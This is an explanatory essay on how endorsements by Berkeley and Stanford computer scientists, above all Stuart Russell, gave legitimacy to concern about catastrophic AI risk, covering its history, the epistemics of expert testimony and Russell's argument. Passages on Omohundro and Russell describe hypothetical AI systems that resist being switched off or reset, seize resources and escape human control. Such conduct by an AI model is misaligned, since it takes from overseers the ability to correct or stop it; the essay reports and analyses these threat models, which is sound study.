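# How endorsement by Berkeley and Stanford computer science professors affected the standing of AI risk concern

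## The concern, the professors and the situation before 2014

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems harm a large share of humanity, either because people misuse them or because the systems escape human control. Existential risk is the subset that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Until about 2014, most of the people who publicly argued for taking these risks seriously were philosophers, physicists and staff of small non-profits. Then some senior computer scientists took up the concern, above all Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Russell and Peter Norvig wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (AIMA), first published in 1995. Some of Russell's colleagues at Berkeley and Stanford later endorsed the concern too. Others publicly called it remote, badly framed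 or a distraction.

An endorsement is a public act, such as a statement, signature or book, by which a person puts their reputation behind a claim. Its most direct effect is to give the claim legitimacy, which means that a given audience accepts that the claim deserves serious attention, whether or not they believe it. A reviewer, for example, can recommend a paper whose conclusion she doubts. Legitimacy also varies by audience, so an idea may have it among the trustees of a foundation but have none among the people who pick papers for a machine learning conference.

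### The claim

By 2014 the argument had a fairly settled form, which Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, reduces to two premises. The first is that progress in AI will at some point jump and produce a generally capable, goal-directed system that can dominate the rest of the world. The second is that almost any goal such a system might have would lead to catastrophe, because more resources and less interference help with almost any goal. If both hold, anyone who builds such a system without great care brings about an existential catastrophe. This explains the interest in alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want.

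The feared harm does not require malice. In the best-known illustration, from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. Changing the order to "one million paperclips, then shut down" does not obviously help. The system can never be completely certain of its count, and each recount makes success slightly more probable, so it has a reason to turn the planet into counting machinery instead.

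Both premises can be challenged. Burden thinks the argument does not need the jump, since other researchers have described gradual routes to the same loss of control. The assumption that advanced AI will single-mindedly maximise something is more doubtful, because humans, the most generally intelligent creatures known, do not obviously maximise anything.

### The advocates

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the oldest piece in 1965. He pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. That first machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The abstract of his paper, *Speculations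 Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, although the proviso about control makes him sound worried.

A few leading figures in computing had similar thoughts. The chronology in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) lists a 1961 warning of AI catastrophe by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1984 that a slight accident of careless design could lead very powerful programs to put their own goals ahead of human ones. But these were asides, and no research programme came out of them.

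Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no formal education after high school, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute first planned to build a safe advanced AI itself, and later turned to the safety problems that anyone's advanced AI would pose. In his early work on what he called Friendly AI, Yudkowsky proposed that such a system should follow, roughly, the wishes people would share if they knew more and thought more clearly. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. His main contribution was the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a more intelligent system would not necessarily be kinder. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought together most of this work.

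The closest thing to a computer scientist's version came from Steve Omohundro, at a workshop in Memphis in March 2008. In the talk, posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he considers any system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever its architecture. Inconsistent preferences lead to wasted effort. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and never be better off. A system able to rewrite itself therefore has a reason to remove its inconsistencies, and if it removed them all, it would behave as if it maximised expected utility (the average value of outcomes, weighted by their probability).

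An agent protects its goals because a later version with different goals would serve the present ones badly. A chess robot resists being switched off because it could then play no more chess. An agent also acquires more space, time, energy and matter because these help with nearly any goal. The abstract of Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008) describes these as tendencies a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them, a qualification that popular retellings can easily omit.

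### Why the field could ignore them

None of these advocates was a computer science professor while making the case. Good was a statistician and Bostrom a philosopher. Omohundro had been a computer science professor at the University of Illinois, according to his website, *Innovative Ideas for a Better World*, but he had left academia by then.

They also hurt their standing by publishing outside the field's established venues. Omohundro's paper appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on "artificial general intelligence", a meeting on the edge of the discipline. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the staff claimed more than 30 research papers, plus dozens of original articles on Less Wrong, a community blog. Few of those papers had gone through peer review before 2012. The style of writing did not help either. Yudkowsky's long 2001 treatise, *Creating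 Friendly AI*, used his own terms, such as "supergoal", did not use the standard notion of a utility function, and cited hardly any of the existing literature, so an AI researcher would have struggled to tell what was new.

The concern was also associated with science fiction. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch, of a Berkeley centre that Russell leads, and David Krueger, of the Montreal institute Mila, suggested that technical writing on existential risk may have been scarce partly because the idea had spread first as a fictional trope and because sensational press coverage deterred some academics. They also blamed a broader habit in computer science of not writing about the harm new technology might do. This is informed conjecture by two sympathisers, but the association with science fiction did bother people who were themselves worried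 about catastrophe. Burden recalls that the astronomer Martin Rees, in his own book on threats to civilisation, placed the prophets of a technological "singularity" at or beyond the "visionary fringe".

The advocates knew they had this problem. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, posted a history of the subject, *AI Risk and Opportunity*. He described Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the singularity, as a novelist. Vinge was also a computer science professor, and one reader asked Muehlhauser to add "professor of computer science" to the description. The reader thought the title would weaken the charge that the concern came "straight out of science fiction". This is only an anonymous comment, but it shows that people in the movement already saw how a professor's title could help them.

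The institute changed its name in January 2013 for a similar reason, although the immediate cause was confusion between its name and Singularity University's. MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". It cited the Stanford AI Laboratory and Berkeley's Center for Intelligent Systems as models of suitably bland names. Russell directed the Berkeley center, according to Edge's *Stuart Russell*.

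Snobbery was only part of the reason for the neglect. Another commenter on Muehlhauser's history, writing as a programmer, objected that Yudkowsky had built no practical AI and that his intuitions suffered for it. A real agent has far too many possible actions to score them all and pick the best, so it searches selectively and takes shortcuts. We may therefore learn rather little about it from conclusions about an ideal maximiser. This objection is serious and had nothing to do with anyone's credentials. The charity evaluator GiveWell published its own doubts about the institute in 2012.

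### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The field examined the question once before 2014 and came away fairly comfortable. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society for AI, commissioned a panel on long-term AI futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. The terms of reference, given in AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*, included the phrase "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, chairs included, among them Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun of Stanford. Russell, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro were not members.

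After months of discussion by email and telephone, most of the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where biologists had met in 1975 to consider the dangers of recombinant DNA. The chairs were quick to limit the comparison between the two meetings, since the biologists had faced sudden progress, while AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), Horvitz and Selman wrote that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on these questions wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were and to turn attention to nearer problems. The other subgroups discussed some of these nearer problems, including privacy, malware that learns, and legal liability for autonomous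 systems. But the panel favoured more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that its likelihood could be estimated.

The interim report mainly states that leading researchers felt comfortable and gives very little argument for their scepticism, so its reassurance relied on authority as much as the later endorsements of the opposite view did. In July 2009, a month before the report, the New York Times had covered the study under a less reassuring headline, "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

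About five years later, in slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist. He said a good fraction of researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work after more than fifty years. This is one insider's summary, but Russell and others spoke up just as AI systems were becoming more impressive, so some of the change in mood would probably have happened without their endorsements. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the long-running study of that name, which Stanford hosts, back to the panel.

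### The Berkeley and Stanford faculty

The word "professor" covers several kinds of post. Associate and full professors at both universities normally have tenure, which is a permanent appointment. Assistant professors are still working towards it. Adjunct professors hold limited appointments, often alongside a main job elsewhere, and emeritus professors have retired. The ranks below are as of about 2025.

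| Person | University and specialism | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley; rational agents, reasoning under uncertainty | Full professor |
| Dawn Song | Berkeley; computer security, attacks on machine learning systems | Full professor |
| Pieter Abbeel | Berkeley; robot learning | Full professor, also at Amazon since 2024 |
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley; interaction between people and robots | Associate professor, on leave to lead safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind |
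| Trevor Darrell | Berkeley; computer vision | Full professor |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Berkeley; statistics, reliability of machine learning | Assistant professor, also head of the non-profit laboratory Transluce |
| Michael Jordan | Berkeley; statistics and machine learning | Emeritus, now at the Inria institute in Paris |
| Jitendra Malik | Berkeley; computer vision | Full professor |
| Alison Gopnik | Berkeley; how children learn | Full professor of psychology |
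| Fei-Fei Li | Stanford; computer vision | Full professor, on partial leave from 2024 to run the company World Labs |
| Christopher Manning | Stanford; language processing | Full professor of linguistics and computer science |
| Percy Liang | Stanford; language processing, evaluation of large models | Associate professor |
| Andrew Ng | Stanford; machine learning | Adjunct; earlier a regular faculty member |

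This list excludes Norvig, who took his doctorate at Berkeley and later became a fellow at a Stanford institute but spent most of his career at Google. AIMA is therefore only partly the work of a Berkeley professor.

Russell had about as much standing as the discipline can give. According to the profile *Stuart Russell* from CITRIS, a University of California research institute, he joined the Berkeley faculty after earning a Stanford doctorate in 1986 and later chaired his department. He also won the Computers and Thought Award, a major prize for younger AI researchers. Nobody could say that he did not know the field, as the programmer had said of Yudkowsky. Gopnik, by contrast, writes about AI as a developmental psychologist, so she is an expert on learning but an outsider to computer science.

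Doctoral supervision links professors across the two universities. Jordan supervised Ng and Liang at Berkeley, Ng supervised Abbeel at Stanford, and Liang supervised Steinhardt there. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of unconnected experts, and their disagreements are unlikely to come from ignorance of one another's work.

### What an endorser may mean

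A professor who "takes AI risk seriously" may believe that the problem deserves research, that the risk is substantial, or that governments or companies should adopt a particular policy. A person can hold one of these views without the others.

The AAAI panel wanted research even though it doubted the danger. A decade later, Critch and Krueger wrote a long technical agenda on human extinction and stated that they were not trying to show it was likely. They also quoted a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at a leading machine learning conference. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would lead to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. 48% of respondents thought society should give more priority to reducing AI's risks, and 12% wanted less. Whether 5% counts as "substantial" depends partly on values, since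 one respondent could call it small and another intolerable without disagreeing about the facts.

People who take the danger seriously have recommended very different policies. I. J. Good thought human survival was at stake and wanted an ultraintelligent machine built soon. Pueyo attributes much of the danger to competitive markets and recommends an economy that stops pursuing growth, which most people who sign letters about AI do not have in mind. Selman made more modest proposals in his slides. He thought AI researchers could agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technology would be much harder and building safeguards into AI systems was more promising. He reported no consensus on what to do about human-level AI, even among colleagues who now expected it.

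## How an expert's endorsement changes what other people believe

Most people who hear a professor warn about AI cannot check the argument for themselves. A foundation trustee may not know how a machine learning system comes to have anything like a goal. If a second professor tells her the danger is imaginary, she has to choose between them without being able to judge their arguments. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/expert problem. John Hardwig had earlier described a layperson's trust in experts as blind. Goldman thinks that goes too far, because someone who lacks an expert's reasons can still have reasons to think the expert has good ones. For example, a listener has much more reason to believe a stranger's difficult mathematical claim if the stranger is a mathematics professor than if he is a nine-year-old.

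### What a layperson can go on

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who know the field (such as credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Experts' arguments give a layperson limited help, because they rest largely on "esoteric" statements, whose truth she cannot judge. But if she sees one expert answer every point while the other leaves objections unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows the subject better. Speed and polish are weaker evidence, because a good debater can have both without knowing the subject.

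A university that awards a doctorate vouches that its holder has mastered the methods and facts that established people in the field consider basic. A credential is therefore good evidence of expertise only on questions that the certifiers themselves understand. Russell's academic posts and prizes are excellent evidence that he knows how AI systems work. They are weaker evidence that he can judge whether such systems will escape human control, since no department certifies anyone in that. The same limit applies to the credentials of a professor who dismisses the danger.

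Goldman suspects that track records are the best evidence laypeople have for judging experts. In 2001 only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see. A layperson can therefore check an expert's old predictions once their dates arrive, and use the results to decide how much to trust new ones.

Checking an expert's track record barely works for catastrophic risk from AI. Nobody has a record of correctly predicting such catastrophes, and a catastrophe that confirmed a prediction would come too late for the confirmation to be useful. A layperson can look up an expert's older forecasts of AI progress, but an expert could be good at those and still be wrong about extinction. Because the arguments are hard to judge and the track records are missing, people rely on credentials and on how many experts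 agree, which probably explains much of the interest in who has signed which statements.

Goldman calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". A later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is gloomier, as its title suggests.

### How much an endorsement should count

Counting heads has a well-known trap. A guru may have a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes, and their agreement adds nothing to his word. Goldman shows why with Bayes's rule, which for a single endorser reads:

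posterior odds = prior odds × P(endorses if true) / P(endorses if false)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the endorsement if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a professor would warn of disaster whether or not the danger was real, the ratio is 1, and his warning should not change the beliefs of anyone who knows this about him.

Suppose a reader gives a claim a one in ten chance of being true, or odds of 1:9. She thinks a professor would endorse it with probability 0.3 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. The table shows her belief after the endorsement, and then after each of three alternative events that could follow it. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities for real professors.

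| What the reader learns | Ratio | Odds afterwards | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | none | 1:9 | 10% |
| The professor endorses the claim | 0.3/0.1 = 3 | 3:9 | 25% |
| Then a second professor from the same circle endorses it | 1.2 | 3.6:9 | about 29% |
| Or a fully independent second professor endorses it | 3 | 9:9 | 50% |
| Or an equally credible professor rejects it | 1/3 | 1:9 | 10% |

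The second professor's ratio must be calculated given that the first has already endorsed the claim. A ratio of 1.2 would fit someone who follows her colleague 60% of the time when the claim is true and 50% of the time when it is false. If she followed him 80% of the time in both cases, the ratio would be 1 and her endorsement would add no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". For her endorsement to add more, she must have some chance of catching the first professor's mistake. She might have evidence of her own, or go through his reasons, think of objections he missed, and find that they fail.

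The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman, roughly, that experts' opinions should be presumed independent until someone shows otherwise. Goldman rejected this because people who work in the same field so often share influences. Doctoral supervision at Berkeley and Stanford is an obvious example, and it weakens the evidence from agreement among sceptics of AI risk as much as from agreement among those worried about it.

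In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but he denies that non-independent opinions are always worthless. He also finds an illegitimate assumption in Goldman's formal argument. A deferential opinion can be informative, as when a colleague who has worked beside Russell for years signs a letter simply because she trusts his judgement. Her signature gives outsiders some evidence that his judgement is good because, unlike a guru's blind follower, she defers to him partly according to how reliable he is.

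A professor's silence can also be evidence against the claim. On the figures above, the professor says nothing with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.9 if it is false, a ratio of about 0.78. Four silent colleagues, if independent, would bring the reader's belief from 25% back down to about 11%. Real silence is hard to interpret, since most professors have not studied the question and many dislike signing things. Still, readers who hear about one worried professor should keep in mind that they have not heard from the rest of the department.

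An endorsement may do much more to make the argument seem legitimate than to convince people that the danger is real. A respected computer scientist will rarely endorse an argument that contains an elementary mistake about computers. A reader who suspected a crank theory therefore has good reason to drop that suspicion, even if her estimate of the risk hardly changes.

### Famous names in peer review

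There is good experimental evidence that readers give status a lot of weight even when they can examine the work itself. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested this with a finance paper by two members of their team. Vernon Smith had won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations. Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute, had 42. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and the team varied whether these researchers saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

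The main comparison uses 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations named no author, so the name could not affect who agreed to review. Of the reviewers who then saw Inoua's name on the manuscript, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw Smith's. About a fifth of the reviewers who saw Smith's name wanted to accept the paper as it stood, compared with roughly 2% in each of the other groups.

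When Smith's name was on the paper, reviewers also gave it higher marks for whether the data supported the conclusions. A laureate's name is some evidence of quality, so one could partly defend the reviewers, but they had the paper in front of them to judge. Huber and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person spreads to things the rater has not judged separately. Highly cited reviewers were no less susceptible.

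Responses to the invitations bear more closely on legitimacy, since they show who was willing to give the paper any attention. When the invitation named Smith, 38.5% of those who replied agreed to review. The figure was 30.7% with no name and 28.5% with Inoua's, a difference small enough to be chance. Smith's fame therefore made people more willing to review the paper, but Inoua's obscurity had little effect at that stage. Reviewers who knew Inoua was the author when they accepted were also milder than those who learned it later, which offset part of his disadvantage.

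Other studies of status report less striking results. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied the author's country and university. They found only weak evidence that either affected the ratings. The bias may be stronger in computing. A review article, *The present and future of peer review*, describes an Association for Computing Machinery conference where reviewers who could see names and affiliations were more likely to favour famous authors, top universities and top companies. The evidence of bias is therefore mixed for university labels and stronger for famous individuals.

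None of these experiments tested endorsement directly. Smith was an economist presenting his own work to economists, whereas Russell endorsed a concern that other people had developed, and part of it was about the future of civilisation, on which he has no special training. The halo effect may well extend to such an endorsement, but the experiment did not test this.

### Why new movements want senior members

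Status also affects whether people are willing to work on a dissenting idea. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross (2005) compared a range of successful and failed attempts to change a field. They define a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme despite resistance from other scholars. Their first proposition is that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people have complaints about the field's central tendencies.

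The main reasoning is that someone who breaks publicly with the mainstream risks their reputation, and probably would not do so for strategic gain alone. They must first have a genuine grievance. Established scholars have the freedom and resources to act on a grievance, while a doctoral student with the same complaint depends on the people she is criticizing for a job.

Their other propositions concern what a movement needs once it exists. It does better with access to funding, posts and prestige, and with places where its members regularly meet potential recruits, such as laboratories, departments and conferences. It also has to frame its ideas to suit the field's existing concerns. A tenured professor can help with each of these by hiring, supervising students, and speaking to colleagues in terms they already use.

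The theory fits AI risk imperfectly. The Singularity Institute had existed since 2000 with no prominent computer scientist at its head, so the movement did not need high status to begin. High status was more plausibly necessary, or nearly so, for the movement to get inside computer science departments. In *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a philosopher of social science also objected to the label "general theory". He thought Frickel and Gross had offered useful generalisations about conditions that help or hinder a movement, but little detail on how particular institutions and networks had produced particular changes.

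People worried about AI were reading this sociology at the time. In MIRI's *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (July 2014), Luke Muehlhauser asked Frickel, one of the two sociologists, who might put such research to practical use. Frickel suggested academics who want to change the direction of their field. He thought that ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances, and that many scientists wrongly believe the best new ideas drive science. He added that the theory was still under development as a recipe. The interview shows that MIRI was thinking about how outsiders' ideas gain acceptance, but it is not evidence that MIRI recruited Russell or anyone else on this plan.

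Frickel's own example was the opponents of climate science, who he said understood the importance of organisation before climate scientists did and succeeded in blocking policy. Organisation can evidently help a false claim too, so a movement's success, or the rank of its members, is poor evidence that it is right.

### A survey at a Harvard event

Few studies have directly measured how a public event changes beliefs about AI catastrophe. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, who is not a professor but is the president of MIRI and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions.

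About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because respondents chose among seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

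| Familiarity with the topic beforehand | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, as expected if they had the most to learn, although the "experts" who lowered theirs were just two people. The survey also asked whether people agreed with a one-sentence 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Agreement was 93% before the event and 96% afterwards, so it had almost no room to rise.

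This audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and its median answer beforehand was already 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, so its views are very little guide to the general public's. There was no control group, but the two surveys were only about an hour apart, so outside news can hardly explain the shift, and random wavering between answer ranges would not produce 29 rises and only six falls. Something at the event probably changed people's answers, but it may have been the arguments, the speaker's manner, Harvard's name on the invitation, or a wish to give the answer that seemed expected. Kestin and Soares, one of whom was the speaker, acknowledge this last possibility.

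The survey provides at most suggestive evidence about the effect of professors. It is consistent with the view that an advocate who is not a professor can persuade newcomers by speaking to them in person for an hour with a respectable host.

### Experiments that change the messenger

Researchers could isolate the effect of a professor's name by giving randomly chosen groups the same text about AI catastrophe and changing only its supposed author. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run, but as of October 2026 no published one appears to compare a computer science professor with, say, a philosopher or a company executive.

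The nearest result concerns a different worry about AI, its environmental impact. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either no message or a short text on AI's environmental benefits or harms, from a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, the favourable texts raised belief in AI's environmental value by about 20 points and the unfavourable ones lowered it by about 29. The scientist and the journalist had almost the same effect. Of the many outcomes measured, the messenger affected only people's interest in AI-enabled fridges, which looks like chance. However, the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientists' authority, and the comparison may understate its effect.

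Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, comes closer to the right design. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each spent 40 seconds looking at a mock social media post about an AI risk. The post was attributed to one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. The study measured fear of AI and how credible participants found the information. The published description of the data gives no results and does not single out catastrophic risk.

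Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI and randomly assigned each to read one of four passages. One was by Russell, who was chosen partly because he is highly regarded. The others were by the computer scientist Bill Joy, by the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, and from a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. Because each author's passage was different, any difference in responses could be due to the text as easily as to the author's identity.

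The content of a message matters too, whoever endorses it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, well behind jobs and children. A professor who publicly endorses the extinction argument is therefore lending his standing to a message that most people find unengaging. Specialists may respond differently. Field cites Vael Gates's 2022 interviews with around 100 AI experts, in which machine learning researchers preferred material that was technical and not very philosophical, and such material tends to come from other machine learning researchers.

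## How Stuart Russell put the concern into the terms of computer science

Russell was well placed to write the kind of technical material that Gates's interviewees preferred. For almost two decades before he began to campaign about what AI might do to humanity, he had also been presenting the question to the field's students.

### Four editions of a textbook

Russell and Norvig ended the 1995 first edition of AIMA by asking what would happen if AI research succeeded. They do not seem to have been especially alarmed. In *Defining Intelligence*, a conversation published on the website Edge, Russell recalled the picture in 1994 as fairly balanced. The benefits could be enormous, but success might also bring massive unemployment, and there was "this question of control".

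In the second edition, published in 2003, Russell and Norvig listed six risks of AI in the chapter *Philosophical Foundations*, starting with lost jobs and ending with the possibility that AI's success "might mean the end of the human race". They added that if AI was likely to do more harm than good, people in the field would have a moral responsibility to redirect their research. The chapter came out five years before the papers by Yudkowsky and Omohundro that the next edition cites, so Russell and Norvig raised the possibility of extinction without relying on those papers.

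The third edition (2009) gave extinction three and a half pages, and each of the other risks only a paragraph or two. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a 2011 post on Less Wrong, quotes the main passages. Russell and Norvig described two of the dangers. A system may misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system mistakenly detects an attack and launches a counterattack. Or its designers may give it the wrong utility function, the numerical measure of what it should maximise. A system designed to minimise human suffering might kill everyone, since people would suffer even in paradise.

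Russell and Norvig considered the most serious danger to be that a system might learn its way into behaviour nobody intended. They quoted Good on the intelligence explosion, summarised Yudkowsky on how to design a friendly AI, and attributed to Omohundro the hypothesis that even a chess program could endanger society. They also restated Yudkowsky's challenge in the field's own vocabulary, apparently changing it a little, as a problem of "mechanism design", the study of how to set rules for agents with their own interests, which an earlier chapter of the textbook had explained. One reader of the post objected that Yudkowsky had claimed no such thing, and that Russell and Norvig had either misread him or quietly disagreed.

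Another reader was delighted and called the passage the biggest boost to the legitimacy of Friendly AI he could think of. MIRI, in *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*, welcomed the "mainstream academic exposure" and pointed out that 1,200 universities used the book.

In the fourth edition (2020) of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig moved the subject into the introduction and stopped attributing the concern to others. They wrote that the field's "standard model", in which people give a machine a fully specified objective, is "probably not the right model in the long run". They also introduced students to the "value alignment problem", but conceded that nearly all the technical material in the book still belonged to the standard model. According to the contents pages of the international edition, about four of the book's more than 1,100 pages cover machines with "unknown preferences".

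### From a conference hall to the BBC

Russell began his public campaign among his colleagues. On 9 August 2013 he chaired a panel called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" in Beijing, at a conference that the Future of Humanity Institute (2013) described as the field's main international gathering. One of the panellists, Anders Sandberg, was a colleague of Bostrom's at that institute. In his slides, *The Future of AI*, Russell wrote that success would be "the biggest event in human history" and, on the next slide, that it might be the last.

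The panel took place on a Friday afternoon, after the last contributed talks, and several speakers wondered whether anyone would come. Bryson (2013), one of the panellists, recalled in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* that the hall was completely full, fuller than for many of the plenary sessions. She concluded that the audience, mostly engineers, really cared about the topic. People may also have come expecting a good argument, as another panellist, Sebastian Thrun, was extremely optimistic. As far as Bryson remembered, Russell recommended that AI researchers think hard and get organised, as scientists had over biological weapons, and do better than the physicists had. He resisted her suggestion that the topic was AI ethics.

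The following April he took almost the same sentence to the general public. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, used a new Johnny Depp film to argue that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". Russell was the only computer scientist among the four authors, since the other two were the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. When The Independent ran the piece on 1 May, its headline named only Hawking. In the text reproduced by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, the central claim was that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

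The article has little argument in it. Hawking and his colleagues ask whether, if aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, we would just reply that we'll leave the lights on. They then name four small non-profit institutes, including MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and complain that little serious research is happening elsewhere. The list amounted to an endorsement of those institutes by Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, and Hawking, then the most famous physicist alive.

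Russell set out his reasoning that November, in a comment on Edge about an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. He wrote that alignment should be an intrinsic part of AI, much as containment is of nuclear fusion research. Fusion researchers treat containment as part of making a reactor work, not as "fusion ethics", and Russell wanted his colleagues to think about alignment the same way.

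His book *Human Compatible* followed in October 2019. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) that it was important partly "as an artifact", because it proved that top scientists now considered AI safety worth writing books about. In 2021 the BBC had Russell deliver the Reith Lectures, its annual series of radio talks by a prominent thinker. He called the first of his four lectures "The Biggest Event in Human History".

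### The argument

Engineers normally give an AI system an objective, such as a destination, a quantity to minimise or a reward to collect, and a method for achieving it as well as possible. In an October 2019 New York Times article that The Lowdown Blog (2019) reposted, Russell stressed that machines have no objectives except the ones we put in. He was worried about machines that take in more information and look further ahead than we do, and so make better decisions in pursuit of whatever we told them to pursue, not about a robot that becomes conscious and decides to hate people.

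The objectives we give machines are nearly always incomplete. Chess is an exception, because the objective comes with the game. For a self-driving car, "reach the destination safely" is incomplete because all driving carries some risk, and a car that put safety strictly first would stay in the garage. Somebody has to decide how much risk a faster journey is worth, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how hard it may brake at the risk of making the passenger feel ill. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig say that such questions are difficult to answer in advance.

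In the Edge comment, Russell explained why a machine will often change things its objective omits. Suppose a system controls n variables and its objective depends on only k of them. It will often set the others to extreme values if that improves the score even slightly. For example, if a company tells a scheduling program to minimise the cost of deliveries and forgets to mention the drivers' sleep, the cheapest schedule will include as little sleep as the other constraints allow. A more capable program will find that schedule more reliably, so the harm from a badly chosen objective grows with the machine's ability.

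In a laboratory, engineers can easily fix a wrong objective by resetting the system, correcting the objective and trying again. But a system able to reason about its own situation would have a reason to prevent the reset, because afterwards it would no longer pursue its present objective. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. He cites Omohundro, who made the same point with a chess robot that resists being switched off.

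Russell's version of the argument is more hopeful than that of most earlier advocates. He and Norvig write that if superhuman AI were a black box from outer space, we would be wise to be careful about opening it. But people design AI systems, so a loss of control would be a design failure, and designers can change a design. *Human Compatible* proposes three principles. The machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should learn about them from what people do. Such a machine has reasons to ask permission, act cautiously and accept correction.

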